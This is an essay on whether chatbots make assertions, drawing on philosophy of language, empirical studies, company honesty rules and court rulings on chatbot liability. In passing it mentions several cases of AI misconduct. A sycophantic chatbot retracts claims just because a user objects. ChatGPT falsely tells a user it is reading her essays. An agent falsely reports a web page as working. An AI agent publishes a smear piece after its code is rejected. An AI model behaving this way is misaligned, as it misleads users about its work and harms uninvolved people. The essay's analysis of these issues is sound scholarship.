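The evidence from retractions is weaker than it looks, because a speaker should withdraw a claim for good reasons, but a sycophantic chatbot may withdraw one just because the user objects. A better test would compare how often a chatbot retracts claims when the user gives evidence and when the user only sounds annoyed.

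### Understanding, attitudes and other minds

A chatbot might produce a true sentence without asserting anything, like a technician testing a microphone. Williams and Bayne consider several requirements for assertion that a chatbot might not meet.

One objection to treating chatbots' statements as assertions is that a speaker can't assert what a sentence means without understanding it, and a system that has only processed text might not know what "red" or "feathery" means. Williams and Bayne reply that blind people partly understand "red", and that concepts such as addition, permission and gene depend little on the senses. They conclude that chatbots partly understand many words, and understand some of them better than a young child does.

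Assertion may also require beliefs and intentions. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams wrote that a machine could make "assertions" only in an impoverished sense, because asserting involves deciding to say something that may or may not match what you believe. Liars assert things they don't believe, but they are still capable of having beliefs, and chatbots may not be. Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne think models probably have states somewhat like beliefs, though the evidence is disputed.

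Grice's and Stalnaker's theories also require a speaker to think about what the hearer thinks. Williams and Bayne accept that models' performance on tests of this ability is brittle. But children under three arguably can't do it either, and adults in conversation often seem to rely on cruder shortcuts. If a theory requires more than adults do when they remark on the weather, the theory may be wrong. This is a good reply to Grice's three conditions taken literally, but it is less effective against the weaker requirement that speakers adjust what they say to what their audience already knows.

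### Whether models grasp the rule

Another objection compares assertion to a game. Nobody can play chess unless its rules are in force, and the philosopher Peter Pagin has said the same of assertion. On one version of the objection, a rule is in force for a speaker only if she understands it. Williams and Bayne answer that chatbots mostly behave as the rules require, so their training may have given them an implicit grasp of the rules.

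Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, used Moore's puzzle to test something close to this in eleven open-weight models and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. They wrote 200 statements such as "The side gate is closed", and asked whether it would make sense for someone to say sincerely, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." They compared this Moorean sentence with a harmless one ending in "but that's okay" and a contradiction ending in "but it isn't". Overall, the models accepted the Moorean sentence less often than the harmless one and more often than the contradiction, as people do. Paraphrasing the Moorean sentence, or inserting a clause between its halves, did not make any family of models accept it more often, so the models were probably not just recognising familiar wording.

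The researchers then kept the sentence and changed the situation. A teacher asks each student to read the sentence on their worksheet aloud and add a comment. Robin's worksheet says "The side gate is closed", and she says the same thing as before. She is now reading the first half aloud, not asserting it, so her comment no longer conflicts with it. Acceptance rose by an average of 53 percentage points when the models reasoned before answering, and by 40 points when they did not.

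A classroom might make any odd remark seem more acceptable, so the researchers also tried "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", no part of which is on the worksheet. Acceptance fell by 4 points with reasoning and rose by 10 without. For the harmless sentence, it rose by 6 points with reasoning and 15 without. Most of the effect therefore came from what Robin was doing with the words.

A model could get this right by working out what someone in Robin's position may properly say. It could also have read about Moore's paradox, on which philosophers have written a great deal. To tell these apart, Zheng and colleagues used the Rational Speech Act framework, a mathematical account in which a speaker chooses words with a listener in mind and the listener reasons back from the words to the speaker's situation. In their worked example, Robin is in one of four states. The names here are only labels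 for following the calculation:

| State | The gate | Robin's evidence | Robin's belief | What Robin is doing | Is the Moorean sentence true? | Is it proper? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | Closed | It is closed | It is closed | Asserting | No | No |
| No view | Closed | None | None | Asserting | Yes | No |
| Doubter | Closed | It is closed | It is not closed | Asserting | Yes | Yes |
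| Reader | Not closed | It is not closed | It is not closed | Reading "closed" aloud | No | Yes |

A person can doubt a claim that she has grounds to make. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a woman on a glass skywalk who has seen the inspection results and many safe crossings but still expects the glass to give way. She has grounds for saying that the skywalk is safe, and she can honestly report that she doesn't believe it.

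Robin can say that the gate is closed, say that it isn't, say that she doesn't know, or utter the Moorean sentence. The Moorean sentence is true in two states, "No view" and "Doubter", so a listener who considers only literal truth will give each a probability of 0.5 on hearing it. This listener wrongly includes "No view" and overlooks "Reader".

Suppose next that Robin says only true things and prefers informative ones. Each true sentence gets a weight of 1 divided by the number of states in which it is true. In "No view", "The gate is closed" has a weight of 1/3, and "I don't know" and the Moorean sentence have 1/2 each. The weights add up to 4/3, so Robin says these sentences with probabilities 0.25, 0.375 and 0.375. She often says the Moorean sentence when she has no view, but never when she is reading aloud, because then it is false. A listener who reasons about her makes the same mistakes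 as before.

Zheng and colleagues correct this by replacing truth with permission. The probability that Robin says sentence *u* in state *s* becomes

P(*u* | *s*) = [A(*s*, *u*) / N(*u*)] ÷ Σ [A(*s*, *u′*) / N(*u′*)]

where A is 1 if Robin may say the sentence in that state and 0 if she may not, N is still the number of states in which the sentence is true, and the sum covers all four sentences. Someone reading aloud may say what is on the page whether or not it is true. In "Reader", Robin can therefore say "The gate is closed", with a weight of 1/3, or the Moorean sentence, with a weight of 1/2. Dividing by the total of 5/6 gives 0.40 and 0.60.

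When Robin is asserting, the justification rule forbids the Moorean sentence in "No view", where she has no evidence about the gate, but permits it in "Doubter", where she has evidence. A listener who reasons about this speaker correctly considers only "Doubter" and "Reader". The belief rule would also exclude "Doubter", because in that case Robin does not believe that the gate is closed.

The researchers used 12 states drawn from the models' own suggestions about why someone might say these things. They asked each model how likely Robin was to say each sentence in each state, and separately how likely she was to be in each state given what she said. In the first task, most models followed the belief rule. They expected the doubter to say that the gate was *not* closed, against her evidence, and most ruled out the Moorean sentence. In the second task, many of the same models judged that the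 doubter might well have said the Moorean sentence. Depending on the model family, they accepted between 2% and 34% of the states that their answers in the first task had excluded, and between 27% and 58% when they reasoned before answering.

The models' written reasoning suggests that they were instead judging the sentence itself. With no context, the models invoked a rule in 70% of the reasoning chains, for instance by naming Moore's paradox or stating that sincere assertion implies belief, and then rejected the sentence. When the context made the sentence acceptable, they usually accepted it by finding another reading of it. No chain went from Robin's evidence and beliefs to what she could properly assert. Claude Haiku mentioned the rule every time it considered the doubter on the skywalk, and about half the time it rejected her sentence because of it. Zheng and colleagues conclude that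 the models learned the paradox "as a fact about sentences, not as a requirement on speakers".

The mismatch between the two tasks supports this better than the written reasoning does, because written reasoning may not show how a model reached its answer. But the study did not give people the same two tasks, and people might also notice that a sentence is odd without working it out from what a speaker is allowed to say. Larger models might also do better. The questions are also about Robin's speech, not the model's own, so a model could explain the paradox perfectly and then make a claim for which it has no grounds.

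A chatbot can also come close to a Moorean sentence. Suppose it states that the Battle of Waterloo took place in 1815 and later, when asked about its nature, says that it has no beliefs. Together these statements imply "The battle took place in 1815, but I don't believe that it did." Few readers would find the date absurd. They may not take the disclaimer seriously, or they may treat the date like an encyclopedia entry, without wondering whether its source believes anything.

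### Whether a false claim can cost a chatbot anything

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, give a different account of when the rules apply. They hold that anything capable of assertion must meet two requirements. Its outputs must have *descriptive functions*, meaning roughly that they are supposed to be true or informative, and the agents it deals with must be able to sanction it. Models with no training beyond pretraining fail the first requirement. Models trained for correctness may meet it, but Butlin and Viebahn argue that they fail the second.

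Sanctioning here means more than complaining. As Williams and Bayne explain the account, it has three conditions:

- The people a speaker deals with keep track of its credibility.
- The speaker is sensitive to the fact that they do.
- Losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

Chatbots meet the first condition, because people can notice how often a particular chatbot is right. Butlin and Viebahn think some may meet the second, because human judgments of their answers shape them during training. They argue that even advanced chatbots fail the third. They suggest that a system would probably have to be conscious, or care about some feature of itself or its surroundings, for anything to be bad for it, and there is little reason to think current chatbots meet either requirement.

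They defend the third condition with the example of a thermometer that has a feedback button. People press the button when a reading is wrong, and after enough presses the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. The thermometer meets the first two conditions, but nobody would say that it asserts that the room is at 20 degrees, or that pressing the button punishes it.

Williams and Bayne agree that a thermometer asserts nothing, but they disagree that this is because it has nothing to lose. A thermometer also can't defend or explain a reading, or switch from reporting temperatures to telling a story. They think that if engineers added all these abilities, it would be less obvious that the device asserted nothing. The example therefore doesn't show that assertion requires having something to lose.

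When a chatbot loses credibility, users may leave, and the company that runs it may lose money and retrain the model. Losing money is bad for the company, but retraining is not obviously bad for the model, just as recalibration is not obviously bad for a thermometer. Low scores in training are not obviously penalties either, since they only change the model.

Agents that carry out long tasks are a harder case. Suppose an agent wrongly reports that a web page is working, and the user finds out. When the agent later needs a password to repair the site, the user refuses to send it because of the false report, and the repair fails. If the agent has the goal of finishing the repair, its loss of credibility has frustrated that goal. Whether this is bad *for the agent* depends on whether having a goal amounts to caring about anything. A chess program that loses a game has also failed to reach its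 goal, and few people would feel sorry for it. Agents come closer to meeting the third condition than chatbots that answer single questions, but their behaviour so far doesn't clearly establish that they meet it.

The condition may also be too strict for people. Someone who posts an untrue claim under a false name and then abandons the account has still made an assertion, but loses nothing when others find out. Butlin and Viebahn can answer that such a person is capable of suffering from a loss of credibility, even if they don't this time. That is a fair answer, but it makes assertion depend on what kind of being the speaker is rather than on what happens in the conversation. People may also want sanctions for different reasons. Retraining a model may make its future statements more accurate without harming anyone, but it doesn't give people someone to blame for a false statement, if they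 want that too.

### Toddlers and cooperative speakers

Williams and Bayne think most of these objections show only that chatbots do not fully have the features of assertion. They compare chatbots with toddlers. A toddler who is asked what she did today might answer "Zoo!", which sounds like a claim that she went to the zoo. But she may have only a confused idea of what her words mean, little sense of what her listener knows, and no worries about her reputation. Her case is like that of a child who has just taken a few unsteady steps and is somewhere between a non-walker and a walker. Williams and Bayne call the toddler and the chatbot *proto-asserters*. They prefer this to the view that a chatbot merely speaks for some person or company, and to the view in Mallory's *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (2023) that users are playing a game of make-believe.

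Mitchell Green and Jan Michel have objected that asserting, like promising or betting, does not come in degrees. This seems right about a single act, but Williams and Bayne are mainly talking about an ability. A child can learn chess gradually even though each move she makes is either legal or not. Still, this leaves them without a clear answer on whether any particular output, such as ChatGPT's statement that it is reading every word, is an assertion.

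The comparison is also between two very different cases, as they acknowledge. A chatbot can defend a claim at length, which a toddler can't. A toddler who learns that the animal in the picture is a rhinoceros, not a dinosaur, may remember it next week, whereas a chatbot may lose a user's correction when the conversation ends. Toddlers also grow into full participants in conversation, while a particular model may never change after its release. For someone deciding how to treat an answer, knowing which of these features a system has is more useful than knowing that it has some.

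Almotahari (2025) argues in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* that chatbots lack a moral attitude that assertion requires. Good speakers choose their words with their partner's goal in the conversation in mind. Almotahari calls this disposition *discursive respect*. In a joint activity, people who receive this respect ought to return it. For example, if you ask a lost-looking stranger at a station whether she needs help, then say you were just curious and walk away when she starts to explain, you have failed to do your part in a conversation you started.

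Almotahari argues that chatbots don't have discursive respect for their users, and so can't cooperate in the way that assertion requires. If a chatbot had such respect, its users would owe it respect in return, but someone who closes the browser tab while a chatbot is still answering owes it no apology. "Assertion" is used narrowly here to mean passing on knowledge by giving one's word in a shared inquiry. Very young children don't assert in this sense either, because adults manage the conversation for them.

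Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller asked why an airport announcement should be an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer does, since passengers learn the same thing in the same way. Almotahari answers that the way they learn it differs, because passengers may learn from the computer as they would from a reliable signal, but they trust the employee to be trying to get things right for them.

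The example of the closed tab doesn't fully support this. Almotahari also suggests that people owe discursive respect only to beings that can suffer from its absence, for instance by feeling small. If so, users may owe a chatbot nothing because it can't be hurt, even if it gives proper weight to their goals. The definition of discursive respect mentions only a disposition to weigh the other person's goal and act on it, which a system without feelings might have. Almotahari can reply that an attitude that creates no obligations isn't respect. But then the argument shows that nobody can wrong a chatbot, and doesn't settle how well its answers serve the person asking.

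### Verdicts with checkable grounds

*No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (Jülich 2026) proposes a rule for uses of chatbots that need one before philosophers agree about assertion. The rule applies whether or not models can assert. In matters such as health, liberty or public debate, it says that a system should answer with a definite yes or no only if it can present a *certificate*, a record of its grounds that an auditor can check and the public can challenge. Otherwise the system should answer "Undetermined".

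The idea comes from the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, who held that people may say something exists only if they can produce it or have a method for doing so. A denial also needs its own grounds. If nobody has shown that a politician took a bribe, that doesn't show that the politician is innocent.

Jülich imagines a citizen asking a chatbot whether a cabinet secretary engaged in serious corruption when awarding oil leases. The standard in force requires, among other things, that the secretary received a benefit worth at least $500,000 and gave favourable terms in exchange. At first, the available records put the value of the alleged benefit between $300,000 and $800,000. The chatbot must answer "Undetermined" and list what is missing, because the range includes the threshold and there is no official finding about an exchange. Later, a congressional committee publishes documents and testimony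 that narrow the range to $760,000 to $840,000, and it finds that the payments bought favourable terms. The chatbot may now say that the conduct meets the standard. The citizen can accept all of this and still ask who set the threshold at $500,000, and why.

This is stricter than the justification rule for people, who need good grounds but don't have to show them first. Jülich defends the difference by pointing out that journalists and experts usually speak under their own names and can face correction or legal action, whereas a machine's verdict may reach many people with nobody clearly answerable for it. On this view, reliability isn't enough, because knowing that a system is usually right gives a citizen nothing to examine in the particular case.

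A system that promised a certified yes or no to every question within its scope would need a procedure that could settle them all. Where no such procedure exists, its designers can let it give verdicts without certificates, treat a failure to prove something as proof of the opposite, or exclude the difficult questions. Jülich thinks it is better to keep the difficult questions and accept "Undetermined" as an answer.

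The proposal works best for claims that an institution has already divided into parts, as the law does with corruption. Jülich also acknowledges that a system has to identify which claim it is making before it can look for a certificate, and leaves that problem unsolved for open-ended text. A certificate for "It's a stunning piece" is hard to imagine, but "I am actually reading them" would have been much easier to check, because the software could have recorded which pages it opened.

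## Whose claim an output is

People often make claims through somebody else. Garcia-Godinez (2026), in *Proxy Responsibility*, gives the example of a jury foreperson who announces, "We find the defendant guilty." The jury has made that claim, whatever the foreperson privately thinks. Philosophers call the speaker the *proxy* and the person or group spoken for the *principal*. If a chatbot can be a proxy, its output may be a real assertion even if the chatbot has no beliefs and nothing to lose, because the assertion belongs to a person or a company.

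### Speaking through a machine

Nickel (2013), in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, divides the speaker's role in two for an earlier generation of programs, which turned data into sentences. The machine supplies the words, while their force as a claim or a promise comes from whoever deploys the machine, if it comes from anyone. Nickel credits the program with the words because Google Maps, for example, could give driving directions from Amsterdam to Irkutsk that perhaps no person had ever considered. He doesn't credit it with their force because he thinks it absurd to hold a computer accountable for an assertion or a promise.

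Nickel compares the machine to a child on an errand. Bart sends his eight-year-old daughter Lisa to buy whole wheat flour, leaving the details to her because he doesn't know the price or the brands. Lisa has to speak well enough to buy the flour, but if anyone asks why they bought whole wheat, Bart is the one who should answer. Nickel also anticipates that a principal might try to avoid responsibility. In his example, a company's program sells airline tickets at prices that leave out a recent increase, and the company then says the sales don't bind it because they didn't reflect its intentions. A real airline made a similar argument about ten years later.

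Green and Michel (2022), in *What Might Machines Mean?*, use conditional commitments to explain how a principal can make a claim it has never thought about. A state that taxes all income at 6% has committed itself to demanding $3,000 from anyone who earns $50,000, though its legislators have never heard of most of these people. A tax collector who writes to one of these earners turns the standing commitment into a demand. The collector doesn't need the elaborate intentions that Grice described, as long as the letter stays within what the state has authorised.

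Green and Michel then imagine two machines that enforce speed limits in a German district. "Traffic I" consists of cameras and a program that posts letters demanding 50 euros from speeding drivers. Because the system has no objectives, they think it only *signals* that the driver owes money, as a tree frog's bright skin signals that the frog is toxic. "RobotCop" patrols the motorway, asks drivers why they were speeding, and chooses between a warning and a fine of up to 20 euros. The best explanation of its behavior would mention beliefs and objectives, as with a human officer, so they conclude that it can warn people and assert things on the police department's behalf. They claim only that such a machine is possible. Williams and Bayne report that under Chirag Arora's much less demanding version of the theory, even talking clocks and thermometers make proxy assertions.

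This account is harder to apply to open-ended conversation. A police department has a policy on speeding and endorses in advance what its machine tells drivers. Williams and Bayne point out that a general-purpose chatbot usually has no principal of this kind. OpenAI had no opinion of Guinzburg's essay, so it is hard to see which of the company's commitments the output "It's a stunning piece" could have put into effect.

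Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, imagines a future version of Amazon's Alexa that takes about a year to learn its owner's habits. If you order chocolate through it and receive socks, Amazon owes you an apology. But suppose the assistant agrees to turn on the oven at six and you come home to cold food. Amazon's technicians find no fault and say the device is still learning. Or it promises to buy a new product for you and then doesn't. A promise is owed to the particular person who received it, and Löhr thinks that in these cases nobody owes you what a promiser would. He calls this a *speech act responsibility gap*. In his view, people must either extend the idea of responsibility to chatbots or admit they have no language for what chatbots do.

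That seems too quick, because a company that sells an assistant knowing it will sometimes fail to do what it promises has chosen to let it produce promises, and a customer can complain about that choice even if every part of the device works. People also have at least one word, Green and Michel's "signalling", for outputs that fall short of speech acts. But Löhr is right that compensation from Amazon is not the same as a kept promise.

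Butlin and Viebahn raise a difficulty that remains even when the principal is obvious. As Williams and Bayne explain it, a spokesperson who reads out a prepared statement only passes on the principal's assertion. A spokesperson who works out answers to journalists' questions makes her own assertions about what the principal thinks, and journalists can blame her if she gets it wrong. Treating a chatbot like the spokesperson with a script leaves out how much the chatbot contributes, while treating it like the one answering questions means it must have the beliefs and understanding that the theory was supposed to do without.

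A defender of Nickel could reply that composing a message is different from being responsible for it. Lisa may choose the flour and the words she uses to ask for it, but her father is still responsible for the purchase. This reply preserves proxy assertion as an account of who is responsible for an output, but it doesn't settle whether the machine also asserts something itself.

### Emails that an agent writes

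An agent that sends email and makes purchases for a named user has a much clearer principal. Suppose Dana tells her agent to have the boiler repaired for no more than $300, and the agent emails a plumber in her name, "I promise to pay $300 if you come tonight." Dana has authorised the agent to do this, much as Bart authorised Lisa. On the proxy account, she has made a promise even though she has never seen the email.

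If the agent offers $500 instead, it has exceeded her instructions, but the plumber cannot know that. In many countries, the law holds a person to some of a human agent's unauthorised promises if that person made the agent appear authorised. The same reasoning is attractive here, since Dana let the software write in her name and the plumber came out at night because of the offer. She would then have to pay even though she did not intend to offer $500.

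Cousens, in *Large Language Models in Large Language Games*, points out that someone who receives a promise, an order or a job offer by email can no longer be sure that a human being wrote it. If only human-written promises count, people will have to stop relying on emailed promises in general. If AI-written ones count too, making a promise can't depend on the speaker's intention, though most theories of speech acts say it does. Cousens prefers to give up those theories, and suggests that the force of an utterance lies in what it adds to the *conversational score*, David Lewis's term for a running record of what has happened in a conversation and what the parties may now take for granted or expect of each other.

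This fits the plumber's situation well, because the email changes what he can expect no matter who composed it. But a score has to show which participant each entry belongs to. It could show that Dana owes $500, or that the agent made an offer and nobody owes anything. Cousens's proposal explains why the email counts as a promise, but explaining why the promise is Dana's still requires something like the proxy account.

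Authorisation works less well for statements about the user. Suppose the agent also writes to a colleague, "I've read your report and I agree with it." Dana may have told it to deal with her correspondence, but that can't make it true that she has read the report. If the agent makes a promise without her knowledge, she can still keep it by paying, but she can't go back and read the report before the email was sent. Her colleague may well accuse her of lying, although she never saw the sentence. In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) warn of the danger that people will have to answer for claims they have not asserted.

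Some agents also produce text that no instruction covers. *The bot that bit back* (2026), from the German internet research institute HIIG, reports that in February 2026 an AI agent submitted code to an open-source project and published a personalised smear piece after the project rejected the code. Whoever set the agent running may be responsible for the harm, but it doesn't follow that this person made the accusations. Similarly, Bart would have to pay for a jar that Lisa broke in the shop, but that wouldn't mean he had broken it through her.

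### Playing along with a character

Mallory denies that there is any real claim to assign. On his view, which philosophers call *fictionalism*, a chatbot's outputs are literally meaningless but have meaning within a game of make-believe. He takes the idea from Kendall Walton. When children agree that the floor is lava, the carpet becomes a *prop*, a real object whose features determine what the players should imagine. The text on a screen is also a prop. When a user reads that the film starts at eight, she imagines that a character has told her so.

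Make-believe can also teach people about the real world. Someone who says that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot invites listeners to imagine Italy as a boot, and they learn where the town is. Mallory thinks people learn film times from a digital assistant in roughly this way.

Mallory's main example is Weizenbaum's program ELIZA playing a psychotherapist called DOCTOR. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on it for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum took this as a sign of delusion. Mallory objects that if she had really believed DOCTOR was a person, she would have thought she was among the first people to meet a new form of life and might have worried about switching it off at night. More likely, she was absorbed in a game about private matters and did not want her employer to watch.

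This is a good reading of the secretary, but it doesn't fit Guinzburg. Someone who was only playing along would have had no reason to ask ChatGPT whether it was really reading her essays. Mallory accepts that some users are deluded and argues only that this is not the normal case. Fisher holds in *Fictionalism about Agentic AI* that AI agents are accountable for what they do only according to a fiction, and wants companies to make clear to users that the agent is a fictional individual. Companies would only have to do this if some users were not already playing along.

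Williams and Bayne object that fictionalism erases the difference between a chatbot and a pocket calculator. Mallory does say that people play a similar game with calculators when they "ask" for a sum and read the marks on the display as an answer. Williams and Bayne think a language model resembles a human speaker more than a calculator does, in substance as well as in appearance.

Mallory replies that better technology makes characters more convincing, not more real. Characters in current video games have expressive faces and complicated motives, but they are as fictional as Pac-Man. He can also admit that language models differ greatly from calculators internally. A parrot's brain represents many things about the world, but it doesn't follow that the parrot means anything by the words it repeats. This answers the objection as long as the internal differences have little to do with the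 outputs. It becomes less convincing if researchers show that a model's representations of what is true regularly determine what it writes, because a parrot's knowledge of its surroundings doesn't determine the words it repeats in this way. Mallory restricts the theory to the chatbots that existed in 2023, when he wrote.

Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds also compared chatbots to fiction in *Role play with large language models* (2023), but on their account the model does the acting. Training on human text enables a model to continue the lines of many kinds of character, and further training and instructions lead it to play a helpful assistant. They illustrate this with twenty questions. A chatbot that says it has thought of an object may not have settled on one. If the user gives up and asks for the answer, the model will name an object that fits its earlier replies, but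 regenerating that reply may produce a different object that fits equally well. Within the fiction, the character has had an object in mind since the start of the game, even though the model had not settled on one. A system that first writes the object down in hidden notes could name that same object each time, so this difference between actor and character depends on how the system works.

### What "I" stands for in "I recommend this drug"

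Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot, built on another company's language model, tells a patient, "I recommend this drug." A recommendation is insincere if the speaker doesn't think what they recommend is a good choice. When a human pharmacist makes the recommendation, it is clear whose opinion matters, but with the chatbot there are at least five candidates.

| Candidate | What it is | What would make the recommendation sincere |
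|---|---|---|
| The trained model | The numbers that training produced, which every conversation shares | The model consistently favours the drug for patients like this one |
| The running program | The computation that produces this particular reply | Its internal states favour the drug while it is producing the reply |
| The conversation thread | Whatever continues from one reply to the next through the record of the conversation | It favours the drug given everything the patient has said |
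| The trained character | The personality that training and instructions give the chatbot | The character, as the conversation presents it, thinks the drug is a good choice |
| The company | The pharmacy that put the chatbot on its website | The pharmacy stands behind the advice and has no hidden motive for giving it |

Chalmers argues that people talk to the thread, a "virtual" entity tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than to the abstract model or a piece of hardware. He compares it to the employees in the television series *Severance*, who have one set of memories at work and another at home. The drug example supports him to some extent. The model is the same for all patients and has no information about this patient's allergies, and different computers may produce the next reply. Only the thread contains what she has said about herself.

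The choice of speaker can determine whether an output is sincere. Suppose the manufacturer secretly pays the pharmacy, whose instructions to the model describe the drug as the best treatment available. The recommendation is insincere if the pharmacy is the speaker, but may be sincere if the thread is, because it may match all the information available to the thread. Nickel describes a similar case, in which a chain of coffee shops pays engineers to make a navigation system send drivers past its shops and call this the fastest route. He says the system's statements are insincere by design, whatever is going on inside it.

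The thread can also be insincere when the pharmacy is honest. This happens if the model's internal states favour an injection but its reply recommends tablets because the patient has said she hates needles. If the pharmacy has given the chatbot the personality of an experienced doctor, the character might sincerely add that she has prescribed the drug for years, which is true within the story even though no such prescriptions were ever written.

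Threads also have less clear boundaries than human speakers. *How to Count AIs*, an article on legal liability, points out that AI agents can copy themselves, split and merge, and that what looks like one agent is often a group of instances running on different models. If the pharmacy's software copies a conversation, and only one copy is told about the patient's allergy and withdraws the recommendation, it is unclear whether the original speaker has changed its mind.

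There may be no need to choose a single candidate. The thread is the best place to check whether the advice took the patient's situation into account. If the advice harms her, she needs someone who can explain it, pay for the harm and prevent it from happening again, and only a company can do all three. A jury foreperson's "we" already works this way, since one person chooses when to speak but all twelve jurors reached the verdict.

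### Where developers draw the line

Companies that train chatbots have to decide which outputs their honesty rules apply to. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, rules out even white lies, but it applies this standard only to *sincere* assertions, which put something forward as true in the first person. Brainstorming, arguing one side of a question, writing a persuasive essay and playing a role that the user has set up do not count as lying. Explaining what a tarot card means without discussing whether tarot works does not count either, if the context makes the framework clear. Anthropic has called statements of this kind *performative*. Companies that build on Claude may give it another name and personality, but Claude should not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely wants to know.

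The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec reach a similar result by limiting who can lift the default rule that the assistant should not mislead the user. A user can lift it, for example by asking for a role-play, but a business that builds a product on the model can't lift it for its customers. The business may have the assistant pose as a different AI model. But if a user sincerely asks which model it is, the assistant may decline to answer and should not lie.

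In both documents, whether a statement is performative or sincere depends on what the user understands. "I recommend this drug" is performative in a hospital drama scene that the user requested, but sincere on a pharmacy's website. This distinction conflicts with a fictionalism that covers every conversation, because it requires the user to start the make-believe. Guinzburg had not started any, so ChatGPT's "I am actually reading them" counted as sincere and broke the rule. A company can publish such a rule without its chatbot reliably following it. The rules also don't specify whose sincerity is at stake. They govern how the character behaves, but leave open whether the company stands behind what the character says.

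### What courts have decided

Courts have had to answer that last question for companies that put chatbots on their websites. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia considered the case of Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother died in November 2022. Air Canada's chatbot told Moffatt that travellers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after their trip, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought flights between Vancouver and Toronto and applied within the week. The airline refused because its actual policy, given on a page the chatbot had linked to in its answer, excluded requests made after travel.

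Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information given by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and that customers had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, which included C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

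The tribunal reached this result without deciding whether anybody had asserted anything. The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which required Moffatt to show that the airline owed him a duty of care, that its representation was untrue or misleading, that it had been careless, and that he had reasonably relied on the representation and lost money. None of these elements depends on what a chatbot believes or on whether anyone at Air Canada meant what the chatbot said. The tribunal treated the chatbot much as Butlin and Viebahn treat a spokesperson reading from a script, although the chatbot's words may not have been scripted.

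The Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, ruled the same way in May 2026. According to Eckert (2026), in *Liability for AI*, a cosmetic surgery clinic's chatbot had described the clinic's two managing directors as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, a title they did not hold. The court ordered the clinic to stop making such claims. The dental trade publication ZWP online reports that the court regarded the chatbot's answers as the clinic's own commercial acts and rejected the argument that the chatbot was a third party. The court allowed an appeal, and the judgment was not yet final in June 2026.

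In *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), the law firm DLA Piper sees the two decisions as a possible trend towards strict liability, which would make companies liable even if they were careful. The Canadian decision doesn't go that far, since the tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care. DLA Piper also notes that neither case came from a high-level court, and that no similar case seemed to have been decided in the United States. California has nevertheless passed a law, AB 316, that stops defendants in civil cases from arguing that an AI they developed, modified or used caused the harm autonomously. They may still dispute whether the AI caused the harm, or whether the harm was foreseeable.

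In both cases the chatbot spoke about the company's own business, where the company had the facts and could have checked the answer. The company behind a general-purpose chatbot is rarely in that position.

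## Shared context and questions with false assumptions

In those court cases the chatbots introduced the false claims, but users also introduce false claims, often without stating them. Someone who asks a chatbot "Why do copper bracelets relieve arthritis?" assumes that they do. If they don't, a reply could accurately describe how copper passes through the skin and still leave the user more confident that the bracelet works.

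### Common ground as a set of possible worlds

Stalnaker's picture of the common ground, as the set of ways the world could still be, makes it possible to say what such a reply changes. Philosophers call these ways *possible worlds*. Two facts are enough for an example, and they give four of them:

| World | Do the bracelets relieve arthritis? | Does the skin absorb copper from them? |
|---|---|---|
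| 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No |
| 3 | No | Yes |
| 4 | No | No |

At the start, all four worlds are open. If a pharmacist asserts that the skin absorbs copper from the bracelets, she proposes removing worlds 2 and 4, where her sentence is false. If the customer accepts this, worlds 1 and 3 remain; otherwise, all four stay open.

A presupposition must already hold in every open world, so "Why do copper bracelets relieve arthritis?" requires a common ground that contains only worlds 1 and 2. While worlds 3 and 4 are open, the question is strictly speaking inappropriate, because nobody has established that the bracelets relieve arthritis.

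But people seldom treat such a question as out of place. Lewis (1979), in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, explained this with a *rule of accommodation*. If someone says something that requires a missing presupposition, the presupposition comes into existence then, within certain limits and provided that nobody objects. For example, a speaker who mentions Fred's children to people who didn't know he had any usually makes it common ground that he has some. Baseball has no such rule, so a batter who walks to first base after three balls doesn't change the count to the required four.

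Between people, accepting what a speaker takes for granted is mostly harmless. In an example from *Common Ground* (Stalnaker, 2002), Alice tells Bob that she can't come to a meeting because she has to pick up her sister at the airport. Bob didn't know she had a sister, but he can safely accept it because Alice would know. When an assumption is wrong, the other person can say so. *Conversational Alignment with Artificial Intelligence in Context* (Sterken and Kirkpatrick, 2025) describes a conversation in which Alice mentions seeing John at the library. Bob assumes John was studying and replies that it won't help him with his exam, and Alice explains that he was reading a novel.

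People also let pass some assumptions they know are false. If Alice refers to "the man drinking a martini" and Bob knows that the glass contains Perrier, he may not correct her, because the drink only serves to pick the man out. Stalnaker therefore defines the common ground by what the parties *accept* for the purpose of the conversation, whether or not they believe it.

Neither reason for going along applies to the bracelets. The user lacks the kind of special knowledge that Alice has of her family, and whether the bracelets work matters to the question. *Accommodation in a Language Game* argues that the goals and plans participants recognise in each other place strong limits on accommodation. A person who asks about an arthritis treatment presumably wants less pain, and accepting a false assumption about the treatment doesn't help with that.

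### What a reply does to the assumption

Suppose we are in world 3, where the skin absorbs some copper but the bracelets do nothing for arthritis. A chatbot could answer as if the assumption were true, challenge it, or ask about it.

| Reply | Worlds left open if the user accepts the reply |
|---|---|
| "Because the skin absorbs copper from them." | 1 |
| "They don't, although the skin does absorb some copper." | 3 |
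| "What makes you think they do?" | 1, 2, 3 and 4 |

After the first reply, only one world is left, and it isn't the actual one. Yet the reply never states that the bracelets work, and its only stated fact, about the skin, is true. The user proposed removing worlds 3 and 4 by asking the question, and the proposal took effect because the reply didn't object.

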